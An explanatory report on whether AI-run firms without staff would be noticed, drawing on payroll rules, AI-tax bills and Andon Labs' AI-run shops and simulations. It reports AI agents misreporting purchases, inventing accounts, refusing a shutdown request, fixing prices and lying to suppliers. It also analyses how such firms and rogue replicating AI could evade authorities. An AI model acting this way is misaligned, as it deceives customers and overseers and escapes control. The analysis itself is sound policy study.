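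The company would have fallen outside Unshell because its owner controlled it, even if its subscriptions counted as income from intellectual property and most of the dentists were abroad. If the owner had handed the decisions to an outside management firm, working from home could have become a problem, because Unshell would have required the company to have premises of its own or for its exclusive use.

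The company could have the most trouble in Cayman, although nobody there would doubt that its customers were real. Selling a service to outside customers isn't a listed activity, but licensing software may count as intellectual property business, which is. If the owner ran the company from Lisbon, it would have no people on the island to do the core work. It could avoid the test by showing that it was tax resident in Portugal, but it would then generally owe Portuguese tax on its profit.

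## What do authorities lose when a firm has no employees?

A firm that pays wages has to report on itself regularly, even when no one suspects it of wrongdoing. A firm with no employees doesn't have to file most of those reports, and several laws that depend on headcount don't apply to it. Mexico's authorities can treat a lack of staff as a sign of fraud, but even authorities that would never do so lose the information in these reports.

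### What a US employer files

While the invented garden-furniture shop had twelve employees, each earning $75,000, it would have had to provide at least these records.

| Record | When | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 941 | Every quarter | IRS | Number of employees, total wages and tax withheld |
| Form W-2 | Every year | The worker, the Social Security Administration and usually the state | Each worker's name and pay |
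| State wage report | Every quarter | State unemployment insurance agency | Each worker's name and pay |
| New-hire report | Within about 20 days of hiring | State directory | The new worker's name and address |
| Workers' compensation records | Usually every year | The insurer | Payroll for each type of job |

The agencies can check these records against each other. The wages on the year's four 941s should match those on the twelve W-2s, and the shop's tax return should deduct a similar amount. Each worker also gets a W-2 and has a reason to complain if it is wrong. The insurer, often a private company, checks the payroll because it determines the premium.

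Suppose the owner transfers all twelve people to a warehouse company and a customer-service agency. Those firms now file the reports, so the government still knows the workers' names and wages, but the reports don't connect the workers to the shop. The shop may not have to report what it pays for their work either, because businesses generally don't file 1099 forms for services they buy from corporations.

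If software replaced the twelve employees, nobody would file anything about the work. The government would also lose $137,700 a year in payroll taxes. It would still get the shop's income tax return, its sales tax returns and the 1099-K forms reporting its card payments. These records show how much the shop took in, but very little about how it did the work.

The IRS is more likely to notice when a firm stops filing payroll tax returns than when it has never filed any. An employer that has filed a Form 941 must normally keep filing, even for quarters without wages, until it marks a return as its last. If it stops without doing so, the IRS may write to ask why. A firm that has never had employees does not have to file the form.

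### Employees as witnesses

Employees can also tell the authorities things that no form covers. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016), the economists Henrik Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez use this to explain why large firms evade less tax than small ones. A large firm needs accurate records of its sales and wages, and many employees have to work with them. If the firm gives the tax authority different figures, any of those employees can expose it, perhaps because of a guilty conscience, a quarrel with the boss or the hope of a reward. Keeping them all quiet gets harder as the firm grows. Tax authorities can therefore collect most of what large firms owe with few audits.

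Suppose each person who knows about a fraud has a 1% chance of revealing it, whatever the others do. If two people know, the chance that both keep quiet is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, so the chance of exposure is about 2%. With 100 people, the chance that they all keep quiet falls to 37%, and the chance of exposure is 63%.

Real employees influence each other, though. Someone who has seen a colleague lose her job for complaining may be less willing to speak up. Most employees of a large company also know nothing about a fraud in its accounts. If only five of its 10,000 employees know, the chance of exposure in this model is about 5%, the same as at a firm of five where everybody knows.

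Evidence from Mexico supports the theory. Todd Kumler, Eric Verhoogen and Judith Frías compared the wages that firms reported to the social security agency with the wages workers reported in household surveys. Larger firms underreported wages less. After a 1997 reform tied workers' pensions more closely to their reported wages, underreporting fell most for younger workers, who had the most to gain from accurate reports. Employees therefore seem to improve compliance most when they benefit from it.

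The IRS also estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of income subject to both withholding and third-party reports, which is mostly wages, and 55% of income with little or no third-party reporting. These estimates cover individuals' tax returns, so they are more direct evidence that payroll reports are valuable than that employees expose their firms.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with revealing about 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%), but still a minority. Money made a large difference. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

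The same economists later estimated that only about a third of frauds at large public companies come to light. The simple model gives that rate when about 40 people know of the fraud, although such companies often have thousands of employees. Having many employees is therefore much weaker protection against fraud than one would expect from the model's figure of 63% for 100 people.

### Suppliers and customers can report too

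A firm without employees still has customers and suppliers who might report it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in its 2024 survey of fraud cases that 43% were detected through tips. About half of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from suppliers. But most of the cases involved people defrauding their own employer, so these figures are only a rough guide to fraud by a firm's owner.

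In the Brazilian state of São Paulo, the government gave shoppers tax rebates and lottery tickets for asking for receipts, and let them complain online about shops that didn't provide one. Joana Naritomi found that retailers' reported revenue rose by at least 21% over four years. Each customer only had to report a single sale, so they didn't need to know anything about the shop's accounts.

All the known complaints about Medvi came from people who didn't work there, and the whistleblower in Navinder Sarao's case was an outsider too. But outsiders usually see only one part of a business. A customer knows what a product cost and whether it worked, but not whether the seller made up some of its expenses. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied Ecuadorian firms after the tax authority told them that their declared revenue differed from what other sources had reported. Firms that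 corrected their returns raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so they owed hardly any more tax. A bookkeeper at one of these firms might have known whether the added costs were real.

A firm with few or no employees may be about as easy to catch cheating its customers as any other firm, because the customers can complain. If it treats its customers well but cheats on its taxes, there are fewer potential witnesses than at a firm with a larger staff.

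### Laws that depend on the number of employees

Many American employment laws apply only to firms above a certain size, and some of these laws also produce information for the authorities.

| Law | Smallest firm normally covered | What authorities may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Injury records under federal safety rules | 11 employees | Injuries and illnesses at work |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, on job discrimination | 15 employees | Workers' complaints of discrimination |
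| Affordable Care Act, on health insurance | 50 full-time employees or the equivalent | How many full-time employees the firm has each month, and whether it offered them insurance |
| WARN Act, on notice of layoffs | 100 employees, mostly excluding part-timers | Plans for plant closings and mass layoffs, 60 days ahead |

Medvi was below all four thresholds, while Hims & Hers was far above them. This is because the laws are meant to protect workers, and their thresholds spare small employers the cost of complying. A firm without workers has nobody to insure or to warn about a layoff.

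A firm would be using a loophole if it escaped these duties while the people they were meant to protect still worked for it. Some firms do this by calling workers contractors while controlling them like employees. Others stop growing just below the number of employees at which a duty begins. In France, where many duties begin at 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with 49.

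Outsourcing can even give workers more protection. The garden-furniture shop had twelve employees, too few for Title VII to apply. If its packers moved to a warehouse company with 200 full-time employees, all four laws would cover them.

Laws about a firm's products, advertising and taxes mostly apply however many employees it has. The Corporate Transparency Act even used a 20-employee test to exempt some larger companies rather than smaller ones.

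### Taxing AI when wages shrink

Payroll also matters to governments because they tax it. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). If AI replaced many workers, tax revenue could therefore shrink while the economy grew.

A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves payroll tax, because the government taxes wages but not AI, as Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, points out in The American Prospect. An employer owes $6,120 as its half of the payroll tax on an $80,000 wage, but owes no payroll tax if it spends the $80,000 on software instead. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, disputes that the tax code as a whole favours automation. Firms can deduct both wages and software as business expenses, so whether the code favours automation depends partly on how quickly they can deduct the software, and on how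 much of the payroll tax workers bear through lower pay.

Four of Ramzanali's 34 options would fall on employers: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. The last two would be hard to apply to a firm that had never hired anyone. A robot tax could apply to such a firm, but the government would have to define a robot. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

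Senate Democrats proposed a robot tax in an October 2025 report that warned of nearly 100 million lost jobs in a decade. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, replied that America grew rich by embracing innovation, not by taxing it. A New York bill would impose a 2% surcharge on the business income of certain corporations that use AI or displace too many employees with it, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*. The bill doesn't appear to have become law.

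The recent federal bills mostly target companies that sell AI. In August 2026, Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. According to Osmonbekov (2026), *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, AI companies would pay either 2% of the value of the tokens (small units of text that AI models process) they sold or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was higher. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, lists the bill only as introduced.

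One clause could make firms that use AI pay the tax. Anyone can run an "open-weight" model on their own computers, so there may be no sale to tax. In that case, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company running the model would pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This might apply to Ben Broca's company, which uses free Chinese models. But it isn't clear whether not hiring people in the first place would count as reducing workforce costs, or whether the tax would cover such a small company.

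Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in September that would tax the largest technology companies on AI and digital advertising (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). The money would pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax linked to data centres. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers are choosing between taxes before deciding what the taxes are for.

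An AI-run firm would bear a tax on AI sellers only through what it pays for AI, as any other customer would. But the tax might create useful records. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes charging it at the point of sale, where the seller knows how much each customer buys. If governments asked for those figures, they could look for firms that spend heavily on AI and have no payroll. The federal bills don't appear to require sellers to report sales by customer, and such reports would miss firms that ran models on their own computers.

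Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood come closest to discussing an AI system that builds up money. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, they suggest that governments may eventually want to tax the resources that highly capable AI systems accumulate. To collect such a tax, a government would have to know which assets an AI system controlled, and it couldn't learn this from a count of employees.

### Reporting jobs lost to AI

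Several governments want employers to report when AI costs people their jobs.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notice | In force since 2025 | Employers planning large layoffs |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Employers planning large layoffs |
| California's SB 951 | Signed, takes effect in July 2027 | Employers planning large layoffs |
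| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature, apparently not yet signed | Listed companies and firms with more than 50 employees |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in both houses of Congress | Large employers and federal agencies |

No employer cited AI on New York's notice in the first year, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Nationally, the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026 for which employers had cited AI. Employers may be more willing to mention AI to investors than to a labour department, though the national total doesn't show how many of the cuts were in New York.

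New York's AI Labor Information Act would go further. *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026) would require firms to estimate each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many it had led them to hire and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. Firms would also have to describe any human oversight of their AI, which is close to having to report who makes the decisions. A firm that didn't report would have 90 days to correct this, after which it could face a penalty of up to $500 a day.

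One state senator objected that firms can't tell whether AI caused a change in jobs (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In August, the bill's sponsors and several unions called on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Lawmakers were still pressing her in September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

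A private firm with no employees would be exempt from the New York bill, and it would have no layoffs to report under the other measures. Even California's new public tracker of AI unemployment relies on unemployment insurance claims, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026), so it can count only people who once had a job. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, but that tracking would have the same limitation.

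These measures might catch a large company that replaced its staff with AI, but probably not a small one. The small businesses that Skyfall AI plans to buy would probably have too few employees for layoffs to require a notice, even if the AI eventually replaced all of them.

None of these measures would have authorities track low headcount itself. Authorities wouldn't need a new law to compare headcount with revenue for most employers, because the IRS already gets the number of employees on Form 941 and the firm's revenue on its income tax return. For firms without employees, the IRS has only the revenue.

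## Would an AI-run firm stand out?

The best-documented AI-run businesses are small shops set up as experiments by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. People work in them, and most have lost money. The shops give some idea of how an AI system behaves in business and who notices its mistakes, but they don't closely resemble the firm in the debate, which has high revenue and no staff.

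### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius, as the staff called the AI, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as its wholesaler.

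Claudius lost money. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On March 31 it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

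Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and another AI agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely stopped. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped a lot. The chief executive may not have helped at all, since it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

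The business was still tiny. Seymour Cash reported in one message that revenue for the quarter so far was $2,649, against a target of $15,000. People also had to keep the business out of legal trouble. The two agents were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius offered someone $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. It could not pay for stock itself, so a person was involved in every purchase.

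Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the AI there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that by June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson didn't think humans could run the office vending machine much better than the AI. Petersson has an interest in saying so, and another test that spring went less well. About 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to an agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then bought everything the night before the conference. It also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The journalist was a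 customer, so this doesn't show how Vendo would have answered the people in charge of it.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also tests AI models in a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests on a slide that Andon Labs showed at a conference, AI Engineer (2026). The length matters because running a real firm requires keeping track of orders placed months earlier.

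Claude Opus 4.6 did best early in 2026, and Opus 4.7 had the highest balance in the results shown at the conference. In the newest results, from a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year in Vending-Bench 2. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the competing models had to share customers, but they suggest that even a leading model in August was much worse at the task than a skilled person.

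The models could email each other under false names and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, had behaved similarly. It lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote from a competitor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

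*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* points out that the models knew they were in a simulation. They might therefore behave differently with real competitors. If they still fixed prices, they would be taking a large risk, because price fixing is a crime in the United States. The Justice Department can spare the first firm to confess, which gives every member of a cartel a reason to report the others. Even if an AI-run firm had no employees, the other firms in the cartel would be witnesses to its price fixing.

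### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. Its founders signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Claude, decides what to sell and how much to charge. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive.

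By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and revenue was far below what the AI cost to run. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers on a sunny afternoon and had to order a drink from Luna by phone. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked an employee to remove it.

Luna hired two full-time workers, but they are legally employees of Andon Labs. In August the shop dismissed one of its workers, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Luna only recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed it and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

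Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened the same month under Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at ordering supplies. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, lists 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins among Mona's purchases. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the 120 eggs Mona bought for a café without a stove. The baristas put its strangest orders on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

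In its first month or so, the café sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. By November, it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

A search for high revenue per employee would miss both shops, because they have several workers and very little revenue. Their records also look ordinary. Luna told Sherwood News that the boutique uses Stripe and Square for payments and Gusto for staff administration, as many small shops do. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the boutique as looking like any other to a visitor.

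The employees saw what was odd about these businesses before any outsider could. Their presence also gave one authority a reason to visit the café. Lichtenberg reports that Swedish labour protection officials scrutinised it and that it passed. Such officials protect workers, so they would have had little to inspect at a business run entirely by software.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Nobody knows how many AI-run firms exist, and no authority has a reliable test for them, so the figures for both here are illustrative. Suppose that 1,000 of the 29.8 million American firms that had no employees in 2022 were AI-run, and that a test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Since none of the 29.8 million has a payroll, the test would have to use something else, such as a firm's payments or the people behind it.

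Now suppose an authority applies the same test only to 5,000 of these firms with very high revenue, of which 100 are AI-run.

| | All firms without staff | Those with very high revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 29,800,000 | 5,000 |
| AI-run firms | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI-run firms the test catches | 900 | 90 |
| Other firms it wrongly flags | about 298,000 | 49 |
| Share of flagged firms that are AI-run | 0.3% | 65% |

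In both columns, the test flags 90% of AI-run firms and 1% of others, so a flag multiplies the odds that a firm is AI-run by 90. Among all firms without staff, those odds start at about 1 to 29,800 and rise only to 1 to 331. Among the high-revenue firms, they start at 1 to 49 and rise to 90 to 49, or nearly two to one.

The IRS did 9,556 field examinations of S corporations in 2019. At that pace, examiners would need 31 years to examine every firm flagged in the large group and about five days to examine the 139 flagged in the small group.

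The 65% depends heavily on the guess that 100 of the 5,000 firms are AI-run. If only five were, the test would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag 50 others, so about 8% of its flags would be right. The 1% error rate is probably too low as well, because many honest high-revenue firms without staff trade automatically or sell software, and would look much like an AI-run firm. With an error rate of 10%, and still assuming 100 AI-run firms, the test would wrongly flag 490 honest firms, and fewer than one flag in six would be right.

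Even so, an authority could check a few hundred firms by hand, but not 298,000. A small AI-run firm would therefore blend in with millions of others, while one with very high revenue would be in a group small enough to investigate, whether or not anyone is doing so.

Combining tests would help with the large group. Suppose a second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Applying it to the flagged firms would leave 810 that are AI-run and about 2,980 that aren't, so more than a fifth of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because an honest firm with an unusual owner might also have an unusual address and fail both tests for the same reason.

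The number of AI-run firms may also grow quickly. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform meant to let AI agents run any company by giving them access to email, telephone and banking. It has a waiting list. If 100,000 of the 29.8 million firms were AI-run, almost a quarter of the firms the test flagged would be AI-run. But by then an AI-run firm would be fairly ordinary, so finding one would be little evidence that anything was wrong.

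### What else could draw attention

Whatever the size of its payroll, an AI-run firm might still stand out if officials can't reach its named owner, or if the owner can't explain what the company does. Being unreachable is a warning sign under Mexico's tax law and on the international list of shell-company signs. But plenty of honest owners miss letters or leave the details to an accountant, and most routine checks establish only that the named person exists, not what that person knows.

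Links between companies are another possible clue. An AI system that runs several businesses might leave the same traces in all of them, just as India's regulator could follow Jane Street's email addresses from one of its companies to the next. But someone would first need a reason to compare the companies, and lawful groups of companies also have many links. A landlord may put each building in a separate company and give all the companies the same address and director.

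Sudden growth could prompt a bank to ask questions, but a firm could answer them by showing that the money came from thousands of real buyers. None of the AI-run shops has had this problem.

Customer complaints seem a more promising way to spot an AI-run firm. They brought much of Medvi's early trouble, and AI systems have made mistakes that customers would report. Anthropic's employees were patient when Claudius asked them to pay into an account that didn't exist, but strangers might have called their bank. However, such mistakes should become rarer as models improve, and complaints describe what went wrong with an order but rarely identify who or what was responsible. Even people who deal with the firm directly may not realise that an AI runs it, since Luna didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI.

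Reporters have shown a lot of interest in AI-run businesses. The New York Times put Andon Market on its front page in April, according to the shop's website. The site calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner". Andon Labs wanted this attention. A firm that said nothing about its management would attract reporters only if it did something else that interested them. The novelty may also wear off. Anthropic noticed that its staff came to find an AI-run business in their office surprisingly normal.

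### LoPucki, Bayern and their critics

Legal scholars began to debate companies run by software well before any existed. Shawn Bayern set out the basic idea in 2014. A person sets up an LLC as its only member. The operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, commits it to do whatever a particular program decides. The person then leaves, and the agreement stays in force. The program still isn't a legal person, but it controls one, so it can in effect own property and make contracts.

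One difficulty is that an LLC normally has members. Under a model law that many American states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without any. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected that reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019). In his view, LLC laws are written for companies with people behind them, and don't let a company continue indefinitely without them.

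Bayern replied to his critics the same year in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* He thought courts were unlikely to block these companies merely because they were strange or because judges feared robots, and he noted that business law has a history of accepting unfamiliar kinds of company. No court appears to have settled the question. The answer may not matter much for detection, because Bayern also argued that one cooperating person is enough. A company with that person as its member would look normal on paper, and Scherer's objection wouldn't apply to it.

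Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument and was alarmed by it. His 2018 article gives several reasons why governments would struggle to control what he calls algorithmic entities. These entities could choose from many kinds of company and could move their registration to another state or country quickly and cheaply. Governments compete for registrations, so any that banned these companies would lose them to others. Governments, especially in the United States, also don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human controller.

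Congress tried to fix that last problem with the Corporate Transparency Act, but the Treasury has since exempted American companies from reporting their owners. LoPucki's description is therefore about as accurate for federal and state registries as it was in 2018, but it is less accurate for banks, which still have to identify the people who own and run a corporate customer. Moving a company's registration doesn't move its customers or its warehouse, so the authorities where it does business may still have power over it.

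LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because the threat of prison doesn't deter software. This may be right, but committing crimes would also make these entities easier to act against, since crimes leave victims and give the police a reason to investigate. The police would have much less reason to investigate an AI-run firm that sold useful software and paid its taxes.

### Rogue AI and business records

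Writers on AI risk have paid little attention to business records. In its account of the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warns that criminals could use AI managers to raise money and that more capable AI systems "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight", but it doesn't discuss how anyone would notice.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a related danger, in which AI systems copy themselves outside anyone's control and pay for computers with money from scams such as fraudulent business emails. The researchers found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, and thought authorities could find it very hard to shut down systems spread across many hidden groups of computers. The victims and their banks would probably notice the fraud long before a tax inspector saw a company's return.

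Some evidence points the other way. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI models could do what they would need to do to survive on their own. The models could rent servers but struggled to pass identity checks. One of the best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran Claudius so badly, so the result is weak evidence about models released since. Still, it suggests that identity checks can be more of an obstacle than checks on how many people a customer employs.

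The company that supplies the AI may have better evidence that an AI runs the firm than any bank or tax authority does. A bank sees a payment to Anthropic or Google, which many ordinary firms also make. The supplier may be able to see the instructions the system received and the decisions it made, but only if the model runs on the supplier's computers, and someone would still have to look at the records.

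### Noticing, identifying and acting

People who say an AI-run firm would be "detected" may mean that someone would notice the firm, that someone would learn an AI system runs it, or that an authority would have grounds to act against it.

| Finding | What could establish it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is unusual | Payments, tax returns or complaints | Amazon stopped about 95% of Click Profit's shops |
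| An AI system directs it | The owner's answers, employees' accounts or the AI supplier's records | Andon Labs says that Luna runs Andon Market |
| There are grounds to act | Evidence that the firm broke a law or a contract | The FDA objected to claims on Medvi's website |

An authority can reach any of these findings without the others. The FDA had grounds to act against Medvi, which was run by people. Swedish officials inspected a café that openly had an AI manager and found no reason to fail it.

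Telling whether an AI system directs a firm is probably the hardest of the three, because even people with full access can disagree about it. Andon Labs says Luna runs the boutique, but the SFGate reporter wrote that people still have to approve its decisions. One employee said, "It's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. If this is unclear in a shop that lets reporters in, an inspector with only a tax return and some bank statements would have little chance of settling it.

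Tax examiners and banks also seldom have a reason to ask who makes a firm's decisions, and if they learned that software does, they might take no further action.

If an authority did learn that an AI system ran a firm, this alone would rarely give it grounds to act. Some laws require disclosure. California bans bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell them something, and the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty for AI systems that deal directly with people. A firm could comply with both by telling customers that they were talking to a machine, without saying that an AI also made its business decisions. Private companies have more freedom to act, since a bank or marketplace can often close an account because it is worried about a customer, without proving that the customer broke any law.

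Authorities would usually act against an AI-run firm because of its conduct. The onion contract and the $10 wage would have been illegal whoever had agreed to them. An authority can punish conduct like this without knowing that an AI system was responsible, but it might then choose the wrong remedy. Suppose a regulator closes a company for fixing prices and bans its director from running another. If the director was only a name on the documents, the AI system could carry on through other companies, and the regulator would have no reason to look for them.
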